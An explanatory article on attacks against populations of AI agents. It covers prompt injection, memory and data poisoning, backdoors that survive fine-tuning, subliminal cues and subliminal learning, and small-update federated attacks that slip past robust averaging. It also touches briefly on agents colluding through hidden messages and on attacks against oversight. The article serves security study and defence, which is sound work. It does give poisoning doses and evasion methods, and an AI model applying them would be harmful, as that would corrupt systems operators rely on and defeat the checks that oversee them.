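# Adversarial manipulation of AI agent populations: model poisoning, small nudges and network effects

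## Agent populations and the ways to attack them

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with instructions, tools and memory. Agents whose outputs reach one another, directly or through shared files and platforms, form an agent population. Adversarial manipulation of such a population means shifting its overall behaviour against the wishes of the people who run it. The attacker makes small changes to each agent or large changes to a few, and relies on ordinary features of the system to produce the wider shift. Many agents run on the same model, read each other's notes and tend to go along with their peers. The subject is part of computer security, but much of its theory comes from research on how diseases, opinions and conventions spread through networks.

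A company's security operations centre (SOC), for example, often receives tens of thousands of alerts a day. *CORTEX* (2025), which describes a team of agents for handling them, cites industry estimates that 40–45% are false alarms. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which a triage agent filters the alerts, adds information about the affected machine and known threats, ranks them, and escalates or closes each one. Suppose a company runs twenty such agents, and an attacker planning a break-in wants them to close one kind of alert, unusual logins from a backup service, more often than they should. A few extra closures look like normal work because closing an alert is so often correct.

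### What an agent consists of

Five things determine what a triage agent does with an alert. The model weights are numbers, set in training, that the model uses to turn input text into output text. Any number of agents can run on the same weights. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions. The context is all the text the model receives at a given step, including the system prompt, the alert, query results and messages from other agents. Memory files keep notes from one session to the next. Tools let the agent act, for instance by searching a log or closing a ticket.

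In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many weaknesses of these systems to a design in which instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. A developer's order and a line from a log both arrive as text in the model's context.

Memory stretches that weakness over time. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describes the cycle with two equations. Before session t, a retrieval step ρ picks out notes that bear on the new task xₜ from the memory that the previous session left behind:

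cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

After the session, a writing step U updates the memory with the record τₜ of what happened:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

τₜ includes everything the agent read during the session. A false statement in Monday's log can therefore enter M, reappear on Thursday as part of c, and influence Thursday's record, which U then writes back into memory.

Agents influence one another most directly through messages. In CORTEX, for example, one agent chooses how to investigate, others query logs and threat databases, and a coordinating agent combines their findings into a decision. Shared memory is at least as common a channel. Most multi-agent triage systems work through one continuously updated context, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), so each agent starts from a context that already contains the previous agents' steps. Agents also read public websites and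 forums, including Moltbook, where the posters are themselves agents. The slowest channel is training, when text that today's models produce becomes training data for later ones. The pattern of who communicates with whom is the population's topology, and an agent with far more connections than most, such as CORTEX's coordinating agent, is a hub.

### What the attacker touches, and for how long

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker controls the training data, the model, the outside resources that the model reads, or only the queries sent to it. This scheme distinguishes between most of the attacks that matter here.

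| Attack | What the attacker does | How long the change lasts | Among the triage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Plants examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants | As long as the trained model stays in use | False "closed as harmless" records enter the archive on which the company trains its agents |
| Model poisoning | Alters a model's weights, or the updates that form them, to the same end | As long as anyone runs those weights | The company downloads a doctored model from a public repository |
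| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in text that an agent reads and then follows | Usually one session, while the text stays in the context | An instruction sits inside one field of a log entry |
| Memory poisoning | Gets a false fact or an instruction into an agent's stored notes | Across sessions, until someone deletes the note | A stored note describes the backup service as a known source of false alarms |

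A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Either data poisoning or model poisoning can produce a backdoor. A triage model with a backdoor might classify every login correctly except those from a machine with a particular name. Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors survived both a customer's fine-tuning and additional safety training.

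Memory poisoning often begins as a prompt injection, but the poisoned memory remains after the malicious text is gone. The attack in *Hidden in Memory* (2026) leads an assistant to store a fabricated memory about its user, which the assistant can later retrieve and use. It produced such memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, which draws on a year of test attacks against deployed agents, reports that a single successful injection was enough to affect later sessions, because the agent carried the poisoned memory into them. Defenders cannot simply switch memory off. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that aggressively writing to and retrieving from memory improves performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more openings.

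Some changes do not fit neatly into any of the four rows. Agents often learn what a tool does from a plain-language description, which a third party may supply. Microsoft warns that a doctored description can alter an agent's behaviour without any change to the agent's code or weights.

A nudge slightly changes an agent's probability of making some choice and looks harmless on its own. The term refers to the size of the change, which can come through any channel. For example, a few training examples or a remark in a shared file might raise an agent's chance of closing a backup login from 5% to 8%. One kind of nudge is the subliminal cue, which is text that shifts a model's answer without giving instructions or relevant evidence.

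Companies already try to nudge AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to make assistants remember a company as a trusted source. Many were placed behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. The companies were real businesses trying to attract customers rather than break into systems. It is unclear how much recommendations changed, since the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

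### From single agents to populations

Everything in the table can happen to an agent that works alone. Multi-agent security studies what changes when there are many agents. The field first appeared publicly at a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023. In February 2025, Lewis Hammond and colleagues published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* through the Cooperative AI Foundation. It lists seven risk factors for interacting AI systems, including network effects and multi-agent security. In May 2025, Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford released a paper on multi-agent security, and its current version has 24 authors.

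The central claim of *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) is that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. As an illustration, the paper describes an experiment in which Jones and colleagues split the task of writing vulnerable code between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one stripped of its safeguards. The two models together succeeded 43% of the time, while either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time.

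Their taxonomy has ten classes of threat. Two concern information. Agents can leak private data as they pass material along, or collude secretly through messages hidden in ordinary text. Exploitation covers agents that use others' computing power or data for their own benefit. In swarm attacks, many agents overwhelm a target together, while heterogeneous attacks divide a forbidden task among models with different strengths, as Jones and colleagues did. Oversight attacks target the systems that supervise other agents. The remaining classes are cascade attacks, conflicts between agents with mixed motives, attacks on robots and their sensors, and manipulation of the people and institutions around the agents.

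Cascade attacks are the class of attack closest to manipulating a whole population. A local hostile act sets off failures across the system, which are difficult to contain because each component's failure may go unnoticed or be hard to locate. Computer worms are an older example. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also point to the crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The crash is therefore a fair example of automated systems amplifying a disturbance, although it did not involve language models.

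The taxonomy also grades attacks along eight dimensions, including how detectable they are, how many agents they affect, whether they spread beyond the point of entry, how long they take and whether the harm can be undone. An attack that is slow, scattered, hard to detect and irreversible is a much harder problem than one that is extreme in a single respect. The attacker's position determines which agents the attacker can reach directly and which through other agents.

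Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that the threats they describe are possible given the structure of these systems but not yet common in practice. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, announce the industry's own ranking of risks, from the security non-profit OWASP, which includes memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents and cascading failures. They name a case of memory poisoning, an attack on Google's Gemini, but they also list the other two risks without naming a case of either.

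### Three routes from a small cause to a large effect

A nudge that moves each agent by three percentage points may move the group by three points, by more or by less. The multiplier is the shift in the population's average behaviour divided by the direct shift in each agent. Suppose the nudged triage agents, working in isolation, close 8% of the suspicious backup logins instead of 5%. If the rate rises to 14% once they work together, the multiplier is 3. If colleagues' objections cancel most of the nudge's effect and bring the rate back to 6%, the multiplier is one third.

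An attacker can have a large effect even if the agents never communicate. Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies do it, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that the many agents built on those few models inherit the same flaws. An attacker who poisons the model beneath the twenty triage agents changes all twenty at once. The multiplier here is only 1, but the damage adds up because there are many copies and they fail on the same cases. Suppose each agent misjudges one alert in ten and three of them vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three share one flaw that causes all their errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single agent.

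A change can also spread from agent to agent. The message carries a payload, the belief, goal or action the attacker wants to implant, and every agent that adopts it can pass it on, so one entry point may be enough. If each carrier converts one more agent per round, the number of carriers doubles every round, and a single carrier grows to over a million in twenty rounds. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues in which one doctored image spread exponentially through a network of up to a million agents.

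But content also degrades in transmission. Hammond's group had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The model is old and no attacker was involved, but a payload that relies on being paraphrased could degrade in the same way.

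The last route uses a few committed agents, which always promote one option and never change position, to sway the rest. Two of the twenty triage agents might mark every backup login as harmless in the shared context, whatever the evidence. The other eighteen carry no payload and run on sound weights, but they take account of what the other agents wrote. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* cites studies in which agents conformed to earlier answers and an early error spread through shared state, although those studies used general reasoning tasks, not alerts. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) cites work in which hostile agents steered the outcome of debates between models.

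Whether two agents in twenty are enough to change the group's choice depends on the response function, which gives the probability that an agent chooses an option based on how many peers it has seen choose it. If that probability jumps once a few peers agree, a small minority can change the group's choice, but if it rises slowly, the two remain outliers. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns an established convention.

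Attacks can combine the routes. In an experiment, Ju and colleagues altered one agent's parameters so that it treated a falsehood as knowledge, and the falsehood then spread to other agents through group chat.

### The argument for concern

The case for taking all this seriously rests on five premises:

1. Small changes in what an agent has learned or reads can steer its choices.
2. An attacker can plant such changes in real systems.
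3. The changes pass from one agent to others.
4. The group amplifies them, so that the multiplier is greater than 1.
5. Checks on single agents miss them.

Each of these five premises can be tested by experiment, and the experiments are covered below in roughly the same order. It helps to consider the premises separately because all five are less likely to hold together than any one is to hold alone. If each held in 80% of systems, independently of the others, all five would hold in about a third. Some attacks need fewer premises. Poisoning a shared model, for example, requires neither transmission nor amplification. An attacker with a few committed agents can alter those agents drastically, but depends heavily on how the other agents respond.

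Amplification is probably the least secure premise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* observes that small, continuous changes in components can produce sudden changes in a whole network, citing power blackouts and market crashes as examples from outside AI. This is a reason to look for tipping points among agents, but it does not establish how common they are. A group that shares information can also correct its members.

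Microsoft's testers had considerable success introducing material early in a session to bias later steps. Neither the material nor any single later step looked clearly abnormal, and most of the systems they tested could not analyse behaviour across a full session. A similar difficulty arises across a population of agents. Three extra closures in a hundred mean little in one triage agent's record, but the same shift in all twenty agents' records at once could stand out if somebody compares them.

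## How small cues steer a single agent

Whether small changes in what an agent reads can steer its choices depends on how the effects of many such changes combine. Percentages are an awkward scale for this. A remark that raises an answer's probability from 50% to 57% cannot add another seven points to an answer already at 97%. Researchers therefore often work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

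log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 94% has about +2.75, and 6% has about −2.75. A nudge that raises a triage agent's chance of closing a backup login from 5% to 8% adds about 0.5 to the log-odds.

Suppose an agent gives some answer 6% of the time, and each of twenty cues adds 0.3 to the log-odds of that answer. One cue raises the probability to about 8%, which would be hard to notice. Ten cues raise it to 56%, and all twenty raise it to about 96%. Most of the increase comes between the fifth cue (22%) and the fifteenth (85%).

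### An additive model of irrelevant text

Language models come fairly close to this arithmetic, as Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) found in *Model Hypnosis*. They studied subliminal cues, and their equation predicts the log-odds of an answer to a prompt s:

ℓ̂(s) = β₀ + β₁(s₁) + β₂(s₂) + … + β_L(s_L)

The prompt has L slots, and each slot takes one of several text fragments. β₀ is the baseline, and βᵢ(sᵢ) is the estimated effect of putting fragment sᵢ in slot i. The equation has no terms for combinations, so it assumes a cue has the same effect whatever the other cues are.

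The experiments used four kinds of cue: the choice of ten animals in a list, the choice of paraphrase for each sentence of a twenty-sentence story about a walk, the placing of typos in that story, and the values in twelve fields of machine-readable metadata. After the cue, the model was asked whether it preferred 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, or whether it was conscious. For each of the twelve pairings of cue and question, Boix-Adsera and Tessler gave 12,000 random prompts to each of 16 open-weight models, which answered without step-by-step reasoning. They read the log-odds directly from the models' output probabilities, fitted the equation and tested it on prompts left out of the fit. The median R², the share of variation the equation accounts for, was 0.75. Values ranged from about 0.3 to 0.99 and were lower on average for typos.

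A smaller test measured what the equation leaves out. Each of the ten slots could hold one of two animals, which gives 1,024 possible lists, few enough to measure them all. In one Qwen model, the effects of single animals accounted for 87% of the variation, and adding interactions between pairs raised the total to 97%.

Ordinary text rarely produces large effects because its cues pull in both directions and mostly cancel. If each of twenty cues is equally likely to add 0.3 to the log-odds or subtract 0.3, the standard deviation of their sum is 1.3. Someone who can pick the direction of every cue can move the log-odds by 6 either way. That is a range of 12, about nine times the standard deviation. When Boix-Adsera and Tessler selected fragments whose effects pointed the same way, they measured a range between the two extremes of about ten times the standard deviation among random prompts.

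In their most striking case, Qwen3-8B read a six-sentence story and answered "no" to the question about harm with 94% probability. After they paraphrased the six sentences without changing the meaning, it answered "yes" with 99.93% probability. That is a shift of about 10 in log-odds, or about 1.7 per paraphrase on average. A single paraphrase of average effect would raise the probability of "yes" from 6% to about 25%, so these cues are not especially weak, even though they look innocuous.

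In longer prompts, each sentence usually contributes less to the effect. In one twenty-sentence example, the effect was spread about as evenly as if 17.6 sentences had contributed equally. The metadata cues were an exception, particularly for the choice between 5 and 7, where a single field containing the digit 5 could dominate.

Some "irrelevant" cues may also be slightly relevant. The animal lists that led Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 5 to call themselves conscious both included a chimpanzee, a whale and a dolphin. Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that a cue may be weakly correlated with one of the answers through associations that different models share.

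They do not explain why the effects add. Bayes' rule offers one possible reason, since independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds of a hypothesis and their logarithms therefore add:

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before it + log of the likelihood ratio

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2025) treats a prompt as evidence about which persona a model should express. Bigelow and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of a persona's answers. Its behaviour changed slowly at first, quickly around 50%, and then levelled off, and their Bayesian model's predictions correlated with held-out behaviour at 0.98. Each further example had somewhat less effect than the one before. These examples were relevant to the persona, so the result does not establish that a list of animals works in the same way.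 They also found that direct changes to the model's internal activations added to the effect of the text. An attacker who had already shifted an agent's baseline, for example through [subliminal learning](#) during training, might therefore need fewer cues.

### Synonyms in ready-made prompts

Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2025) had already studied steering by wording in *LLM Whisperer*, which first appeared in 2024. They considered a service that supplies ready-made prompts and quietly swaps in synonyms to favour a brand or a political answer. They tested six small open models on 524 requests, such as a question about the best laptop, and changed at most seven words in each.

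Replacing a few words in a request with synonyms increased how often a model mentioned the target by as much as 78.3 percentage points. The average increase was between about 0.3 and 2 points, depending on the model and subject, even among targets that the model already mentioned at least occasionally. For most requests the synonyms have almost no effect, so an attacker has to search for the few where the effect is large.

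Lin and colleagues then showed prompts and responses to 845 people, using six pairs of prompts chosen for their large effects. The altered and original versions were statistically equivalent in 42 of 48 comparisons on measures such as clarity and satisfaction. In four of the six product categories, people who saw responses to the altered prompt were more likely to pick the target brand.

### Misleading an agent with true statements

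A nudge does not have to contain anything false. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) built an attack from three roles, all played by GPT-4.1-mini. A Writer selects truthful reports that make a chosen rumour plausible. An Editor cuts the material into short posts and orders them, and a Director checks each post against the sources and demands revisions. The posts never present the rumour as established, so the agent that reads them has to infer it. In one example, posts placed a police officer at the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. The agent concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts did not establish this.

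The experiment covered 1,090 rumours from six news events and 14 models. Each agent read the posts and wrote a report before learning the rumour, then judged whether the posts supported it. Acceptance ranged from 42.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku and exceeded 65% in twelve models. Some rumours were unverified rather than false, and agents may already have believed a few, so these rates somewhat overstate how many new errors the attack caused. Acceptance also depended on how the posts were written. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, it was 77.0% with the full procedure and 26.8% with posts that one agent wrote from a single prompt.

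Hu and colleagues also measured belief in log-odds, on a separate set of successful attacks. They identified the post that raised a model's belief most when the model read it alone. On average across six models, deleting that post from the full sequence lowered the log-odds by 2.7 more than deleting another post at random. Inserting it into ordinary coverage of the same event changed the log-odds by only 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This differs from the additive pattern in Model Hypnosis. Much of the effect of a true but suggestive post depends on the posts around it, so an attacker who controls only one post may achieve little.

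Asking several agents did not solve the problem, because they all read the same posts. A majority vote of five agents still accepted 60–75% of the rumours, depending on the model family. A separate judge that saw the posts and the agents' reports accepted 58–70%.

Hu and colleagues also tried a monitor that warns an agent when posts promote a claim but no single post establishes it. The warning and a new option to answer "uncertain" together raised the share of correct decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. But the test set contained 158 rumours and 80 true claims, so an agent that accepted no claims would have scored 66%. Agents with the monitor scored 68–77% in the more favourable of two settings. In the original setting, the monitor found a directly supporting post for only 39% of the true claims, which suggests that part of the gain came from general caution.

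### Forced choices and weak opinions

Every question in Model Hypnosis required one of two answers. This format can make a slight leaning look like a firm decision, when a model writing freely might have said it had no preference. Lin and colleagues let their models write freely, and synonyms still changed which brands appeared, though usually only slightly. Many agents also face forced choices in their ordinary work, such as a triage agent that has to close an alert or escalate it.

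A single small feature of a page can also determine what a shopping agent chooses. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested 3,600 agents, built on six models, in a simulated online grocery. They rotated which product was the target, so that agents without a nudge would choose it half the time. With reasoning switched off, agents chose the target 92% of the time when it was preselected and 96% of the time when a cue said other shoppers preferred it. Both nudges are visible, and popularity is arguably relevant evidence, so neither counts as a subliminal cue.

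Following such a feature can help an agent. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) describes a game in which agents spent points to uncover information before choosing a basket of prizes. The older models tested were more susceptible to nudges than people were. But when the game offered the basket with the most prizes as a default, GPT-4o Mini's average score rose from 143 to 180 points, so an agent trained to ignore defaults would have done worse.

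A more serious limitation is that models probably have no settled view on whether 5 is better than 7. This matters because, under the additive model, the twenty cues that lift a 6% answer to 96% would lift an answer with a probability of one in ten thousand only to about 4%. Boix-Adsera and Tessler note that when a baseline is close to 0 or 1, cues can shift the log-odds considerably without changing the usual answer. For the commercial reasoning models, they screened the questions and concentrated on those where the baseline was not extreme. Their results therefore show that cues can settle an open question, but not that cues can overturn a conclusion for which the agent has strong evidence.

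Even when a model knows a fact, small cues can sometimes change its answer. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) addresses cases in which a model answers a factual question correctly and then gets a paraphrase of it wrong. The triage agents would be most vulnerable on ambiguous decisions. Harmless-sounding wording is unlikely to hide an obvious intrusion, but if an unusual login could equally be routine maintenance, the probability that an agent treats it as an intrusion may be close to 50%, where each cue shifts it most.

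### Whether reasoning helps

One might expect a model that reasons step by step to discard irrelevant text. Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested this by searching for the most extreme prompts in each direction, then collecting 100 fresh answers to each. The results for four commercial models were:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Cue | Answer | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Low, medium and high | Animals | "Yes", it is conscious | 0% | 100% |
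| Gemini 3 Flash | High | Animals | Prefers 5 | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Low | Typos | "Yes", the harm is right | 31% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | Themes of an essay collection | Disagrees that the harm is right | 8% | 76% |

The essay themes included mercy and violence, which are more closely related to the moral question than animals or typos, so the other three results are harder to dismiss. Reasoning did not remove the effect on questions the models had left open.

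In the grocery experiment, the effect of reasoning depended on the nudge. On average, high reasoning effort reduced the default's share from 92% to 86%, but raised the share of the product that other shoppers preferred from 96% to 98%. Models differed widely. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning effort eliminated the default's effect, reducing its share from 84% to 48%. Hu and colleagues found that instructions to reason step by step slightly increased acceptance of rumours in the two small models they tested, from 67.8% to 70.9% in one and from 74.9% to 81.7% in the other. When evidence is suggestive, reasoning may help an agent find stronger arguments for the wrong conclusion.

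### The cost of finding the cues

Nobody can tell by reading which paraphrase will push a model towards "yes". Boix-Adsera and Tessler needed 20,000 random prompts for each setting on the open reasoning models and between 2,500 and 12,000 on the commercial ones, plus further queries to check the best candidates. A provider could notice thousands of near-identical questions, but the victim would not, since the attacker can query the same model through another account, or run it privately if its weights are public.

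An attacker could also search for cues on one model and use them on another. Among the 16 non-reasoning models, prompts that Boix-Adsera and Tessler had optimised on one model usually pushed others in the same direction, especially within a model family. Transfer was significantly better than chance for animal cues and for some of the paraphrase and metadata cues. This test compared only the direction of the effect, and a push in the right direction may be too weak to change an answer. The test also did not cover transfer to the commercial reasoning models. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) reports that an association tied to a single token, the unit in which models process text, did not carry over from one model family to another. A cruder scoring method had made it seem to carry over, but only because of the lengths of the numbers involved.

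Cues found in isolation must also keep working when other text surrounds them. Boix-Adsera and Tessler reworded the sentence around a list of animals in fifteen ways. The rewording changed the models' baseline preference between the numbers 5 and 7, but the effects of the animals stayed almost the same. However, the surrounding text was only one short sentence. A triage agent reads its cues alongside a system prompt, query results and notes from earlier sessions, much of which bears directly on its decision.

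## Poisoning a model that many agents share

A change to a model affects every agent that runs on it, whereas a cue in an agent's context works only while the text is there, and the attacker has to get it into each agent's context. Whether an attacker can change the model depends on who supplies its weights and training data, and on how much of the change survives the rest of training.

### Federated learning and robust averaging

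Model poisoning first became a research topic in federated learning, which lets many devices train one model without sharing their data. Phone keyboards that predict the next word are a typical use. In each round, a server sends the joint model G to m participants chosen at random from n. Participant i trains the model on private data and returns the difference between the resulting local model Lᵢ and G. The server adds up the differences and scales the sum:

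Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ + (η / n) · Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Gₜ)

The constant η sets how far the joint model moves in one round. If η = n/m, the new model is the average of the local models.

Averaging dilutes each participant's contribution. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) overcame this dilution by enlarging the malicious update before submitting it. If the server averages 100 updates, an update made 100 times larger keeps its full effect. In their experiments, one attacker who took part in one round gave the joint model a backdoor that worked every time. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, an attacker who controlled 8 of them reached 50% accuracy on the backdoor. An attacker who could poison only the participants' training data needed 400 participants to reach the same accuracy.

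A server could look for oversized updates, but many federated systems hide individual updates from the server to protect privacy. Where the server can see them, it can replace the plain average with a more robust rule. The median rule takes the median value of each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum keeps only the update with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours, on the theory that malicious updates lie far from honest ones.

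All three rules rely on the attacker having to make a large change. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small changes to many parameters can be enough for an attack. Honest updates differ from one another, so a malicious update within their normal spread can go undetected. In an example with 24 corrupt participants out of 50, the paper calculated that malicious updates could be up to 1.75 standard deviations from the mean, and in its experiments even one standard deviation sometimes gave the attacker control. With 20% of participants corrupt, the attack could halve an image classifier's accuracy, or plant a backdoor without reducing accuracy at all. *Fall of Empires* (2019) reports a similar weakness in Krum, which withstood large manipulations but failed against small ones when 11 of 25 updates were malicious.

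The rules also work best when honest participants have similar data, but phone users' data differs from user to user. Their honest updates then vary so much that the server can hardly tell which one is malicious. In *SpectralKrum* (2025), Krum's mean accuracy under attack was only 26–28%, worse than the simple median's. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum even made their attack stronger.

This work is mostly of historical interest for AI agents, because a company that trains a leading model does not usually accept weight updates from strangers. But the weakness that Baruch and colleagues exploited is still relevant, because a filter that removes outliers can miss many small changes in the same direction.

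### How many documents a backdoor needs

Much of the data for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, comes from the public web, where anyone can post. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of this data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption an attacker would have to plant more text to poison them.

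Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all at the two smaller sizes, trained on half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish.

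The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The poisoned models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in other settings. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the poisoned examples' smaller share of the data. The attacker probably also benefits because no clean document contains the trigger, so none counteracts the poisoned ones.

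Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour that a user would notice at once. Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents could make a model slightly prefer one supplier, or judge one kind of login more leniently. Those behaviours have no rare trigger, and a lot of clean text influences them. The pretraining experiments also stopped before the later training stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. When the researchers continued training on clean data, a second backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German, gradually weakened.

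### What survives later training

Two follow-ups from 2026 tested poisoned models after further training, and the results differed between backdoors and preferences. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then put each model through clean fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on computer tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run a command the attacker chose.

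The agent tried each request 32 times, and the attack counted as successful if it worked at least once. When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of requests with the smallest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 92.7% with the largest. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command, and they scored as well on standard tests as unpoisoned agents. The success rate for a single attempt may be much lower, but a company that runs many copies of an agent gives the attacker many attempts, and one success may be enough.

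The dose was about 100 million tokens, far larger than in the 250-document study. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, or roughly 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount Souly and colleagues used. At this smaller dose, the largest model with the rare trigger ran the command on only 1.4% of requests, compared with 20% at the full dose in a comparable run. The result for gibberish therefore does not fully carry over to a more demanding behaviour. But this was a single training run on a small model, and success rose with model size in every configuration they tested.

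Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tried to plant preferences without any trigger. Their poisoned text favoured one company over a competitor, for example Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a statement in favour of the target than to the same statement with the names swapped. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the increases over clean models, in percentage points, were:

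| Parameters | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the preference, and more of it in larger models. The last two figures may be partly noise, because a tenth of the poison left a larger effect in the 709-million-parameter model (2.7 points) than the full amount did. When the poisoned text was not formatted as dialogue or questions and answers, no measurable effect remained in the largest model.

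The backdoor thus grew stronger with size while the preference faded. A likely reason is that fine-tuning trains the model on ordinary questions, which can overwrite a general preference, but never includes the trigger. This makes it harder for an attacker to nudge every answer slightly. Both experiments, however, used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and Graf and colleagues fine-tuned on general chat and safety data, which did not target the planted preference.

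Poisoned text also has to reach the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments posted under web pages, using simulated comments. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and the data filters then kept 5.5% of the remaining pages:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, although many sites may block it. Other companies' filters may also be stricter than the openly published ones they tested. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In their tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the claims meant to shift beliefs.

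*AI Integrity* (2026) calls such attacks "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot control which documents survive or what the model learns from them. The paper considers it unclear whether poisoning pretraining data can instil a sophisticated loyalty to the attacker. Poisoning the later stages of training gives the attacker more control, but most of that data comes from private sources that an outsider would first have to infiltrate.

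### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filters that look for suspicious content can miss training data that carries a trait without mentioning it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same base model on the rest. Afterwards, the student often named owls as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and that it also appeared in the small open model Qwen2.5-7B.

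The usual explanation depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Suppose the teacher is the base model with its weights moved slightly in some direction, so that its numbers differ slightly from those the base model would have written. Training adjusts the student's weights to reproduce those differences. Because the student starts from the same weights, this tends to move it in the teacher's direction and give it the teacher's other habits too. In a model with different weights, learning to write the same numbers has no particular connection to owls. This explanation fits a teacher with altered weights better than one that only has an instruction in its prompt. For a prompted teacher, other researchers propose that the student learns to reproduce the internal shift that the instruction caused.

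The effect depends on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues found it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the surrounding text. In one test, a student trained with a standard system prompt named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the same prompt, but 12.9% of the time when tested with none. The rate before training was 8.9%.

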